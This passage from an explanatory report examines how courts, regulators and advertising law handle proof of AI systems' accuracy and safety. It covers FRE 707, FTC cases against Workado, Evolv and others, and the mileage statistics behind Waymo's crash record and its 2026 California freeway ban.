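In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked whether the presumption should change, in a call for evidence titled *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, gives 15 April as the closing date. The ministry lists the call as closed, without an outcome. The government that issued it left office in 2026, and the presumption still stands.

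Restoring section 69 would not be enough for AI. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in criminal justice, told the ministry that both the old section and the presumption are out of date for probabilistic systems. Both rules depend on whether a computer was operating properly, and Epic's first sepsis model presumably was, even though most of its alerts were false. Similarly, a facial recognition program that returns the wrong man as its best guess has not necessarily malfunctioned. A court needs to know how often such matches are right, and a certificate of proper operation does not show that.

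### Proposed Rule 707 in the United States

American federal judges have drafted a rule that addresses reliability. Under the existing Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party that calls an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not will help the court, rests on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case. If the expert used an AI tool, these requirements cover the tool too. But if a police officer with no technical training runs a photograph through a facial recognition program and tells the jury the result, Rule 702 does not clearly apply, because no expert has testified.

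The drafters wanted to close this gap. The version of Rule 707 they published in August 2025 would apply when a party offers "machine-generated evidence" without an expert and Rule 702 would cover the same conclusion if a witness gave it. The court would then have to find that the output met Rule 702's four requirements. Simple scientific instruments would be exempt. UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* reproduces an earlier version of the rule.

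The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) collected some cases that show how uneven the present rules are. In *Weber*, a New York case from 2024, an expert had checked a damages calculation with Microsoft's Copilot but could not remember what he had typed or explain how Copilot worked. The judge tried Copilot, got a different figure each time, and found the expert's calculation untrustworthy. A federal court in Delaware rejected an expert's patent scores because he could not explain how his software had produced them. A court may therefore exclude AI evidence because an expert can't defend the tool, yet admit such evidence from a witness who knows even less about it.

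In *Gatlin v. Welle*, a St. Louis case in the same collection, police arrested and jailed a man largely because of a mistaken facial recognition match. The officers had no training in the software, and the match came from a database consisting largely of people of colour who had received traffic tickets. A court has let him pursue a claim that the department failed to train its officers. Rule 707 would not have prevented his arrest, since it governs what a jury hears, not what police may act on. The rule is a limited answer to MiDAS for the same reason, because MiDAS penalised people long before anyone reached a court.

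The proposal drew several objections:

- The American Bar Association called it redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026), because the rules on experts already cover sophisticated computer analysis.
- The Justice Department, which prosecutes federal crimes and so often offers such evidence, predicted that the rule would "create problems where few problems currently exist". Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* (2026) notes that the department had cast the only vote against publishing it.
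- The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) complained that "machine-generated" is so vague that, taken literally, it covers a computer printout.
- Others feared that a rule for AI evidence without experts would encourage parties to do without them. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that they can already do so.

Roth's reply seems right, and it also weakens the argument that a new rule would be redundant. The existing rules are adequate only if judges apply Rule 702 to a witness who isn't an expert, which its wording does not clearly require. It is harder to tell whether the problem arises often enough to need a new rule. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, records that some commenters saw no current problem, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said it was already occurring, especially in criminal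 cases.

The committee rewrote the rule in response. The May 2026 draft covers the products of "artificial intelligence" instead of machines in general, and requires reasonable notice to the other side. The party offering the output would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, the court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests with a low error rate. If nobody can explain how a system reaches its results, the judge should usually exclude them, but could still admit them if an expert described the system's training and provided good validation studies.

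Under the draft's explanatory note, judges should also ask whether the training data represent the people in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether evaluators independent of the developer have had access to it. Epic would have had trouble answering these questions about its sepsis model in 2018, as would most developers who have only their own test results. The new definition may exclude some older software, because it covers systems that make "predictions, recommendations or decisions", and a ledger like Horizon arguably makes none of these.

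Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* points out that even if a judge finds the output reliable before the trial, the jury may see it without an expert whom the other side can cross-examine. The redraft only partly solves this problem. The note suggests warning jurors that machines make mistakes, which is some help, but the defendant would still have no expert to ask how the system would handle a blurred photograph.

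The rule's prospects are poor for now. In May 2026 the committee decided to consult specialists in the autumn instead of publishing the new draft. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee's 15 October meeting in Boston opened with a panel on deepfakes, which raise the separate problem of forgery (Brinsa, *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, 2026). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the whole project on AI evidence.

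Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, has suggested another route, summarised in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026). Witnesses generally may not repeat in court what another person told them, because that is hearsay. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to AI output and use the existing exceptions to decide which outputs a jury may hear. One attraction of this approach is that AI output would be excluded unless an exception applied. The committee had doubted that hearsay law fits AI output, since the usual remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the speaker, and nobody can cross-examine a program.

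### Testing before use in federal agencies

Rules of evidence apply only once a dispute reaches court, but U.S. federal agencies must test "high-impact" AI before they use it. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set this requirement in Memorandum M-25-21, issued on 3 April 2025. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. An automated finding of benefit fraud would clearly qualify, although the memo does not bind state agencies like Michigan's.

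The tests must reflect the results an agency expects in actual use. If a vendor withholds its code, model or data, the agency must test the system from outside, for example by sending it queries and checking the answers. It must also assess the system's likely impact, monitor it in use, train the people who operate it, and provide human oversight. People harmed by a decision should have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. Agencies had a year, until 3 April 2026, to put these practices in place and document them. After that, they were supposed to stop using any high-impact system that did not comply.

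Small, time-limited pilots are exempt from the requirements under certain conditions. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a practice for a particular system after finding in writing that following the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and review it every year, and the agency must publish a summary. The second ground for a waiver is broad, because an agency that depends on a system can nearly always say that stopping it would disrupt critical work.

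The public record for 2026 contains more information about which AI systems agencies use than about how well those systems work. In January the Department of Homeland Security published an inventory that listed Mobile Fortify, a facial recognition app for immigration officers, as high-impact and deployed. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, one of the two agencies using it, had not finished its impact assessment. The deadline was still two months away, so this was not necessarily a breach, but officers had been using the app on the public since the previous year. Even after April, outsiders can't easily check compliance, because agencies must document their practices for OMB but need not publish their test results.

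The memo also sets no minimum accuracy. If a federal agency tested a system like MiDAS and learned that 44% of its fraud findings did not hold up even after an investigator had seen them, the agency would have to decide for itself whether that was good enough.

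## American advertising law and AI accuracy claims

Federal agencies must test a high-impact AI system before they use it, but its seller may already have advertised its accuracy. American law has put the burden of proof for such claims on the seller since the early 1970s. Under the *substantiation doctrine*, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces, an advertiser needs a "reasonable basis" for an objective claim before making it. According to Venable's *Advertising Law Tool Kit* (2026), objective claims generally concern attributes that someone can measure or otherwise verify. They include "98% accurate" but probably not "the smartest scanner on the market."

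The doctrine comes from a 1972 case about Pfizer's advertisements for a sunburn ointment. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a law review note from the period, points out that an unsupported claim breaks the law even if it turns out to be true. The FTC (1984) sensibly explains in a policy statement that anyone who makes a factual claim about a product implies that they have grounds for it, and people would rely on the claim less if they knew the seller was guessing.

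How much evidence is enough depends on six considerations, known as the Pfizer factors:

- the type of claim
- the product
- the consequences if the claim is false
- the benefits if it is true
- the cost of developing the evidence
- the amount of evidence that experts in the field think reasonable

The Pfizer factors include the harm a false claim would do, which Hay and Spier's rule for placing the burden of proof does not consider. A company that advertises a weapons scanner for schools therefore needs much better tests than one that advertises a playlist generator. The factors don't set a minimum accuracy, so a company may sell a detector that is right 60% of the time as long as it doesn't claim more. If an advertisement says "tests prove" or cites another kind of support, the seller must have at least that support.

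Evidence gathered after an advertisement runs doesn't make the advertisement lawful. If a company advertises 95% accuracy in January and first tests its product in March, the January advertisement was unlawful even if the test confirms the figure. The FTC may consider the March test when deciding whether to bring a case or how strict an order to impose, and it often won't sue over a claim that has proved true.

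If a case reaches court, the advertiser has to show what evidence it relied on (the burden of production, in the terms of *Schaffer*), and the FTC has to prove that this evidence was inadequate (the burden of persuasion). An advertiser with no evidence loses, so silence doesn't help it, unlike in Hay and Spier's model.

The Federal Trade Commission Act bans both deceptive and unfair practices. A practice is *deceptive* if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is *unfair* if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Deception requires a claim or an important omission by the seller. Unfairness requires neither, so in principle it covers a harmful product that nobody has advertised. Most of the FTC's cases about what AI products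 can do are deception cases.

### Workado's AI detector

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold a tool that estimated whether a person or an AI system had written a text. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado claimed on its website that the tool was 98% or 98.3% accurate on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard, and that it was trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays. From September 2023 to August 2024, unlimited use cost $49 a month.

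Workado had neither built nor tested the model. Two students in Norway developed it for a bachelor's thesis on detecting machine-written academic text, then put it online for anyone to use. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Its page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, lists an accuracy of 98.2% on such abstracts, very close to the figure Workado advertised. The same page offers another of the students' detectors, which was trained on Wikipedia-style introductions as well as abstracts and would have come closer to matching Workado's description.

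The students had also tested the academic model on non-academic text and published the results, which Workado could have found for free. The model's best accuracy on a mix of human and AI writing was 74.5%, and it identified only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. These were the relevant figures because Workado's customers were mostly submitting marketing copy.

When the FTC announced the case in April 2025, it said the product "did no better than a coin toss" and gave its accuracy as 53%. EPIC (2025), a privacy group that supported the case, used the same description. But 53.2% is the detector's sensitivity, the share of AI-written texts it caught. If half the test texts were human-written and both figures come from the same test, the accuracy of 74.5% implies a specificity of about 96%, whereas a coin toss would wrongly flag half of all human writing. An editor who used the detector on 100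 blog posts, ten of them AI-written, would catch about five of the ten and wrongly accuse about four human authors. That is still a poor result and far below 98%, but it is not what random guessing would produce.

Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations and paid nothing. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued in August 2025 and lasting 20 years, bars the company from making claims about how well its products detect AI content unless it has competent and reliable evidence each time it makes them. CyberScoop's *Workado settles with FTC over allegations it inflated its AI detectors' capabilities* takes this to mean the company must keep retesting as language models change. This seems right, since the evidence must be timely as well as sufficient.

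Workado must also keep its test data and protocols, along with any evidence that contradicts its claims. It must document how it kept training data out of the tests and why the test data suit the way people are expected to use the product, which would have been hard to explain for a marketing tool tested on research abstracts.

Outsiders may not see these records. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) described a duty to post a summary of the evidence online within a day of making a claim, but the final order contains no such duty. EPIC and the Center for AI and Digital Policy asked the FTC to require independent testing. The FTC declined, saying the order already required evidence, which could include independent tests. It also rejected EPIC's request to call Workado's conduct unfair as well as deceptive.

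### Weapons, faces and hospital notes

In November 2024 the FTC brought a case against Evolv Technologies, whose scanners screen people for weapons at the entrances to schools and other buildings. The scanners use low-frequency electromagnetic fields to detect the size, shape and composition of concealed objects (Ferguson 2024, *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). The FTC disputed several of Evolv's claims, including that the scanners detected all weapons, ignored harmless items like laptops, and cut staffing costs by 70% (ConsumerAffairs, *FTC sues Evolv over claims about its AI-powered security system*).

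The scanners had missed some weapons, including a seven-inch knife later used in a school stabbing, and had raised many false alarms. A single missed weapon disproves a claim to detect *all* weapons. That claim is also hard to meet alongside a claim to ignore laptops, because a more sensitive scanner normally raises more false alarms.

The settlement banned Evolv from making unsupported claims about weapons detection. It also required the company to let certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. The FTC noted that schools were generally locked in for several years. The right to cancel was therefore the most useful part of the settlement for them, since a ban on future advertising does little for a buyer already bound by a contract. Holyoak (2024), one of the commissioners, supported the complaint but opposed the cancellation right.

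The following month, the FTC brought a case against IntelliVision, which makes facial recognition software for products such as home security systems. The company had advertised that its software had "zero gender or racial bias" and one of the highest accuracy rates on the market, was trained on millions of faces, and could not be fooled by a photo or video. The FTC alleged that it lacked adequate support for these claims. Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* reports that the training images showed only about 100,000 people, and that results from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that tests facial recognition, undermined the other claims. According to Hunton's *FTC Issues Proposed Consent Order Against IntelliVision for False or Misleading Claims*, the settlement bars the company from misrepresenting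 its software's accuracy, how its performance compares across different groups of people, or its ability to detect fakes. Once the order was final, each violation could cost up to $51,744.

States have their own consumer protection laws. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software drafts summaries of patients' records for hospital staff. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that at least four major Texas hospitals used the software, and that it had produced more than 5.4 million summaries for the company's clients. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, with "hallucination" meaning an incorrect or misleading output. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* quotes Texas as calling this rate "likely inaccurate".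 Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its figure in a statement to the HIPAA Journal.

To be 95% confident that severe errors occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 summaries, someone would have to check about 300,000 summaries against the patients' records and find no severe errors. If the true rate were one in 100,000, there would still be about a 5% chance of finding none in a sample that size. The meaning of the rate also depends on what Pieces counted. If the rate was per statement, for example, and each summary contained 50 statements, up to one summary in 2,000 could contain a severe error.

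The Texas remedy addresses that second problem. According to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*, Pieces must either clearly disclose the definitions of the metrics it advertises or have an independent auditor substantiate its claims. The agreement lasts five years, though Pieces says it can ask Texas to end it after one. The settlement does not establish how often the software was wrong, so hospitals still have only a disputed number.

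### Enforcement since 2025

Evolv, IntelliVision and Pieces all settled during the Biden administration, and IntelliVision's order became final in January 2025. The FTC continued to police accuracy claims under its new Republican leadership, which brought the Workado case. But the agency became much more reluctant to hold an AI company responsible for what its customers might do.

The clearest example is Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes the FTC's original complaint, from September 2024. One of Rytr's tools wrote customer reviews, often adding specific details the user hadn't supplied, and subscribers could generate unlimited reviews. The FTC argued that Rytr gave people the means to deceive others and that the service was unfair in itself. Rytr agreed to a 20-year ban on offering the tool.

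In July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told the FTC to review its past orders and, where appropriate, seek to change or set aside any that unduly burdened AI innovation. In December the two remaining commissioners voted to set aside the Rytr order, with the company's consent. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* gives several reasons. The complaint had not identified any published fake review or alleged that Rytr knew customers were breaking the law. An honest customer could use the tool for a first draft. The commissioners also argued that the original theory would make pencil and printer manufacturers liable.

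These objections to the complaint are good, but they don't entirely defeat it. Unfairness covers practices that are *likely* to cause substantial injury, so the FTC did not need to find a published fake. Rytr's own records showed that some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, which few honest customers would have reason to do. The comparison with pencils is weak because a pencil doesn't invent details about a product its owner has never tried. In *The Growing AI Conundrum*, Smith had backed the FTC's campaign against fake reviews on behalf of the consumer group Truth in Advertising.

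The FTC rarely sets aside a final order on its own initiative. Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence* counts only one or two other examples in two decades. The agency has continued to act on false claims about what AI products can do, although the article said in early 2026 that it had largely stopped bringing such cases. In August 2026, the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 over false claims about "Active Listening", a marketing service they had sold as AI-powered.

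Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reports that the FTC has also proposed a policy statement warning companies that they may violate the ban on deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with AI laws in Colorado and other states. A developer could then face conflicting state and federal demands.

### Buyers and bystanders

A seller can avoid the substantiation doctrine by claiming less. In the email that the FTC made Workado send to its subscribers, the company said it hoped they would use the tool "as a guide to further improve your writing". That claim is very hard to test, and Workado can keep selling the detector that way without learning how often it is right. Implied claims limit this somewhat, since anyone who sells an "AI detector" implies that it detects AI. The FTC also acted against DoNotPay, which advertised a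 "robot lawyer" without testing whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. But a seller who makes vague claims has much less to prove than one who publishes an accuracy figure, and may take customers from a careful company that honestly reports 80%.

The FTC also acts late. Workado had offered its detector since at least November 2022, and the final order came almost three years later. In the early 1970s the FTC publicly demanded evidence from whole industries at once. In its 1984 statement it dropped this practice as too costly for the results, and it has since asked companies for their evidence one at a time, usually in private. A school district choosing a scanner therefore can't learn from the FTC which manufacturers have good tests until a case is over, and there may never be a case. A company that makes an unsupported claim for the first time may face only an order not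 to do it again.

Buyers also have a remedy in warranty law, which they can use without waiting for an agency to act. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on sales that nearly every state has adopted, a factual claim about goods that forms part of the bargain is an *express warranty*. If the goods don't live up to it, the buyer can claim damages. The law also implies some warranties, such as that the goods are fit for their ordinary purpose. If the seller knows what a particular buyer needs and that the buyer is relying on the seller's judgment, the law may also imply a warranty that the goods suit that need.

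A seller who makes an accuracy claim without evidence violates the substantiation doctrine even if the claim turns out to be true, but breaches a warranty only if the claim is false. A false claim breaches the warranty even if the seller tested it well, and it may also violate advertising law, because the FTC can charge sellers with making false claims as well as unsubstantiated ones. Warranty law also puts the burden of proving a breach on a buyer who has accepted the goods, so a hospital suing over an error rate would have to measure the rate itself. Sellers can disclaim implied warranties, for example by selling a product "as is", and many software contracts do. Courts also disagree about whether a software subscription counts as goods.

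Neither remedy helps people who never bought the product very much. A freelance writer whose client wrongly rejects an article because of Workado's detector has no contract with Workado and may never have seen its advertisements. Private individuals can't sue under the Federal Trade Commission Act, and state laws that allow private suits often protect only the purchaser.

The FTC can sometimes help such people by treating the buyer's conduct as unfair. In December 2023 it alleged that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had used facial recognition that wrongly identified customers as shoplifters, and that staff then followed, searched or publicly accused them. According to the FTC, Rite Aid had not checked the system's accuracy before using it, even though one supplier's contract disclaimed any warranty of accuracy. Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance. The FTC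 could probably still bring this case under its reasoning in Rytr, because the injuries had already happened. It would now be harder to challenge a system that is likely to hurt people but has not yet done so.

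## Driverless cars and the number of miles needed as proof

The FTC requires advertisers to have evidence for their claims, but it sets no general rule for how large a test must be. For driverless cars, companies can count the miles driven, and a simple calculation gives the minimum number needed. Fatal crashes are so rare that a fleet must drive an enormous distance without one before its record is meaningful evidence of safety. In 2013, about 1.09 people died on American roads per 100 million vehicle miles.

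### The zero-failure formula

Suppose a car has a small chance *R* of a failure, such as a fatal crash, in any one mile, and that the miles are independent of each other. Its chance of driving *n* miles without a failure is

$$(1-R)^n \approx e^{-Rn}$$

A clean record is good evidence only if a car with a failure rate of *R* would have been unlikely to achieve it. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *R*, a tester needs enough miles that such a car would get through them without a failure only 5% of the time. For any confidence level *C*, that means setting $e^{-Rn}$ equal to $1-C$, which gives

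$$n = \frac{-\ln(1-C)}{R}$$

At 95% confidence the top of the fraction is almost exactly 3, so the tester can simply divide 3 by the rate. (The 300,000 hospital summaries that someone would have to check to support Pieces' error rate come from the same formula.)

In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the formula to the American death rate and got 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had 55 cars at the time and had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously since 2009.

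Injuries and minor crashes are much more common than deaths, so they need far fewer miles:

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not prove, before release, that driverless cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. Waymo's cars have since driven almost 275 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The company collected this evidence by deploying the cars as a taxi service, so nobody could have required it before release.

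### Deaths and software updates

The formula applies only to a fleet with no deaths. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have three deaths in 275 million miles on average. A fleet twice as safe would average one and a half, and would have none only about 22% of the time, so it would usually fail the test. After one death, the same method requires about 435 million miles in total, and after two it requires about 578 million. Measuring the death rate itself takes many more miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that, for a fleet that matched human drivers, an estimate accurate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles.

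Someone also has to decide which deaths to count. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of vehicles waiting at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. The Waymo was not at fault, but the human statistics also include drivers who were hit through no fault of their own, so a fair comparison has to include this crash. Driverless Future argues that the RAND report should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, since one crash can kill several people. That change raises the requirement only slightly, to 291 million miles.

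A bigger difficulty is that the formula assumes the car stays the same. Waymo updates the software across its fleet and adds up the miles from all versions. It defends this by pointing out that smaller groups of miles have less statistical power, and that researchers also pool different manufacturers' versions of features like automatic emergency braking. Pooling is reasonable if the updates are mostly improvements, but a bad one could go unnoticed in the total. If a new version doubled the rate of injury crashes and the fleet drove 5 million miles with it, there would be three or four extra crashes at Waymo's current rate, and the pooled rate would rise by about 2%.

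A regulator could restart the count of injury crashes with each major version, because a few million miles would be enough, but if it restarted the count of deaths, no company would ever finish it. For new versions, Waymo relies instead on simulations, other tests and a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is safe enough to release.

### Waymo's crash record and the human benchmark

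Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over the full distance, that is roughly 180 injury crashes instead of about 1,020. Crashes that killed or seriously injured someone were 95% fewer, or about 3 instead of 58.

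The human figures take more work to produce than Waymo's. Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and traffic estimates from the counties where it operates, and keep only the data on passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars used, which excludes freeways. They then give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, since dense districts usually have more crashes. The human benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix, so a comparison with the national average could have been badly misleading in either direction.

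The researchers next raise the human injury rate to account for crashes that were never reported to the police. A federal study estimated that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, whereas Waymo must report every crash in which someone alleges an injury. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and Waymo's advantage would be 74% instead of 82%, so the correction does not account for most of the result. They make no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those comparisons probably understate Waymo's advantage a little.

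Comparisons of crash rates can also mislead if they count crashes for one group and crashed vehicles for the other. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. If a company's car drives 100 miles and hits an outsider's car, the company also records one crash in 100 miles. Comparing that with the human rate of one in 200 would make the company's car look twice as dangerous, although it crashed no more often per mile than either person. Waymo avoids this error by counting crashed vehicles for both its own cars and human drivers.

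Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals. Their largest peer-reviewed study covered 56.7 million miles, and eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* lists its main results as 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, 92% fewer pedestrian crashes and 96% fewer crashes at intersections. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, looked at insurance claims instead of police reports. Over 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers and no bodily injury claims. The lack of injury claims is weaker evidence than it sounds because 3.8 million miles is a short distance, but a later study of 25 million miles found 92% fewer injury claims.

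### How well the record stands up

The most obvious objection is that Waymo chose the methods and did most of the analysis, but the crash reports go to the federal government, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, did its own study of crashes from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes, over about 50 million driverless miles.

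The IIHS researchers compared only crashes serious enough for an ordinary driver to report to the police. After removing duplicates, crashes off public roads and cases in which the automation was off, they had 736 crashes involving several companies' vehicles. From the reports, they judged that 22% were serious enough, and 64 of these involved a Waymo with no human driver. According to Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. Even if the researchers had wrongly discarded as many Waymo crashes as they kept, its rate would still have been about 37% lower than that of human drivers. But Waymo supplied the mileage figures, since no one else records them, so the study is not completely independent of it.

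The advantage also varied a lot by city. IIHS found a 71% reduction in Los Angeles but 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo did 4% worse than human drivers, though it had driven too few miles there for the difference to mean much.

Another objection is that Waymo chooses where it drives. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars use only urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. Matching the human benchmark to the same districts answers much of this objection, but the results don't apply to places the cars have never been, and none of the cities in the data gets much snow. The benchmark also doesn't account for time of day, because the traffic data are annual averages. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that the IIHS study left out freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen.

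The Philadelphia Inquirer also correctly points out that driverless cars are often empty, so a crash has fewer people to injure, but this can't explain most of the difference. Waymo also had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle, and airbags go off even when a Waymo is empty. Its cars also hit fewer pedestrians and cyclists, which can't be explained by the cars having fewer people inside.

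Waymo agrees that it has driven too few miles for a statistically meaningful comparison of deaths, and it doesn't publish a separate death rate. The 95% reduction covers deaths and serious injuries together. Since the two tend to have similar causes, the reduction is fairly good evidence that the cars also kill fewer people, but the combined figure might not reveal a rare kind of failure that is nearly always fatal.

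The last objection is that an average can hide rare situations in which the cars do badly. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has written books on the safety of driverless cars, argues in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025) that "risk hot-spots", such as negligent driving behaviour, matter a lot to whether people accept the cars, even when the overall failure rate is good. Waymo's recalls contain several examples. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for road safety, describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again while its lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road. The first fault endangers children getting off a school bus, but a fleet could make that mistake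 many times before the injury rate changed.

### The freeway ban of November 2026

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in 2025, and by November 2026 it did so in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA in July, describes six events in April in which cars drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put some operational fixes in place. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones and into lanes where construction was under way. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given more weight to avoiding some other hazard.

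Waymo stopped freeway driving again, began installing new software on 16 June, and returned to the freeways on 25 June. The new version was supposed to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority, and slow the car down when it might be in one.

The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 5 November three cars entered a construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, and a video of it spread widely.

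On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) quotes the department as calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered places where people were working. Waymo then paused freeway driving in its other markets too, but continued to serve ordinary streets.

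Waymo replied that the construction incidents on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions, and its recall papers report none for all eleven incidents. The zero-failure formula shows how little that proves. If each incursion had a 24% chance of ending in a collision, eleven in a row would still pass without one about 5% of the time. So at 95% confidence, the record shows only that the risk per incursion was below about one in four. Even that overstates the evidence, because three cars that enter the same closure are not really three separate tests.

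The 82% figure did not help in deciding whether to ban the cars, because it excludes freeways and so couldn't show whether Waymo drove well there. Adding the freeway miles would not have revealed the problem either. An incursion into a closed lane does not change the injury rate unless there is a crash, so the DMV had to rely on near misses. Waymo's cars may still be safer than human drivers on freeways overall, but road workers have to stand in the closed lanes, and a lower average risk for everyone else does little to protect them.

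California's ban stays in force until Waymo shows the DMV that it has corrected the problem. Waymo had no final fix by the end of November. Its latest recall covers 4,488 vehicles, and the interim remedy is to keep them off freeways.

### Who has to show that the cars are safe

California comes closest to requiring proof before release. A manufacturer needs separate DMV permits to test cars with a safety driver, to test them without one, and to offer them to the public. For the last of these, according to the state's utilities commission, which regulates paid passenger service (CPUC, 2026), the manufacturer must state the conditions in which the cars are designed to drive, supply certain information and certifications, and satisfy the DMV that the cars do not pose an unreasonable risk. It must apply again before making some changes, including expanding into new areas.

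The company therefore bears what *Schaffer* calls the burden of persuasion, because it loses if the DMV is not satisfied. However, "unreasonable risk" has no numerical threshold, and no rule requires the company to show 275 million failure-free miles first. The freeway incidents also happened after Waymo had permission, so the DMV could base the permit only on the evidence available when it granted it.

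California has since tightened the process. Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* describes a December 2025 draft under which manufacturers would submit safety cases and the DMV could ask outside experts to review them. The draft would also replace annual reports of every human takeover with monthly or quarterly reports of system failures. Sierra Daily News reports that the final rules include stricter criteria for safety readiness and let local emergency officials order driverless cars out of an area.

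The DMV can also take a permit away. A regulator that depends on a company's evidence must be able to punish the company for withholding it. In October 2023, the DMV suspended the permits of Cruise, a rival of Waymo, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. The DMV cited the danger and also found that Cruise had misrepresented information about its technology's safety.

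Federal law requires much less before release. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting the federal safety standards, and NHTSA does not approve a model before sale. The standards mostly cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, so an ordinary car with Waymo's sensors on the roof can meet them without anyone having tested how well the software drives. NHTSA can investigate afterwards and order a recall, but it then has to show that a defect creates an unreasonable safety risk. Companies often recall vehicles themselves, as Waymo did.

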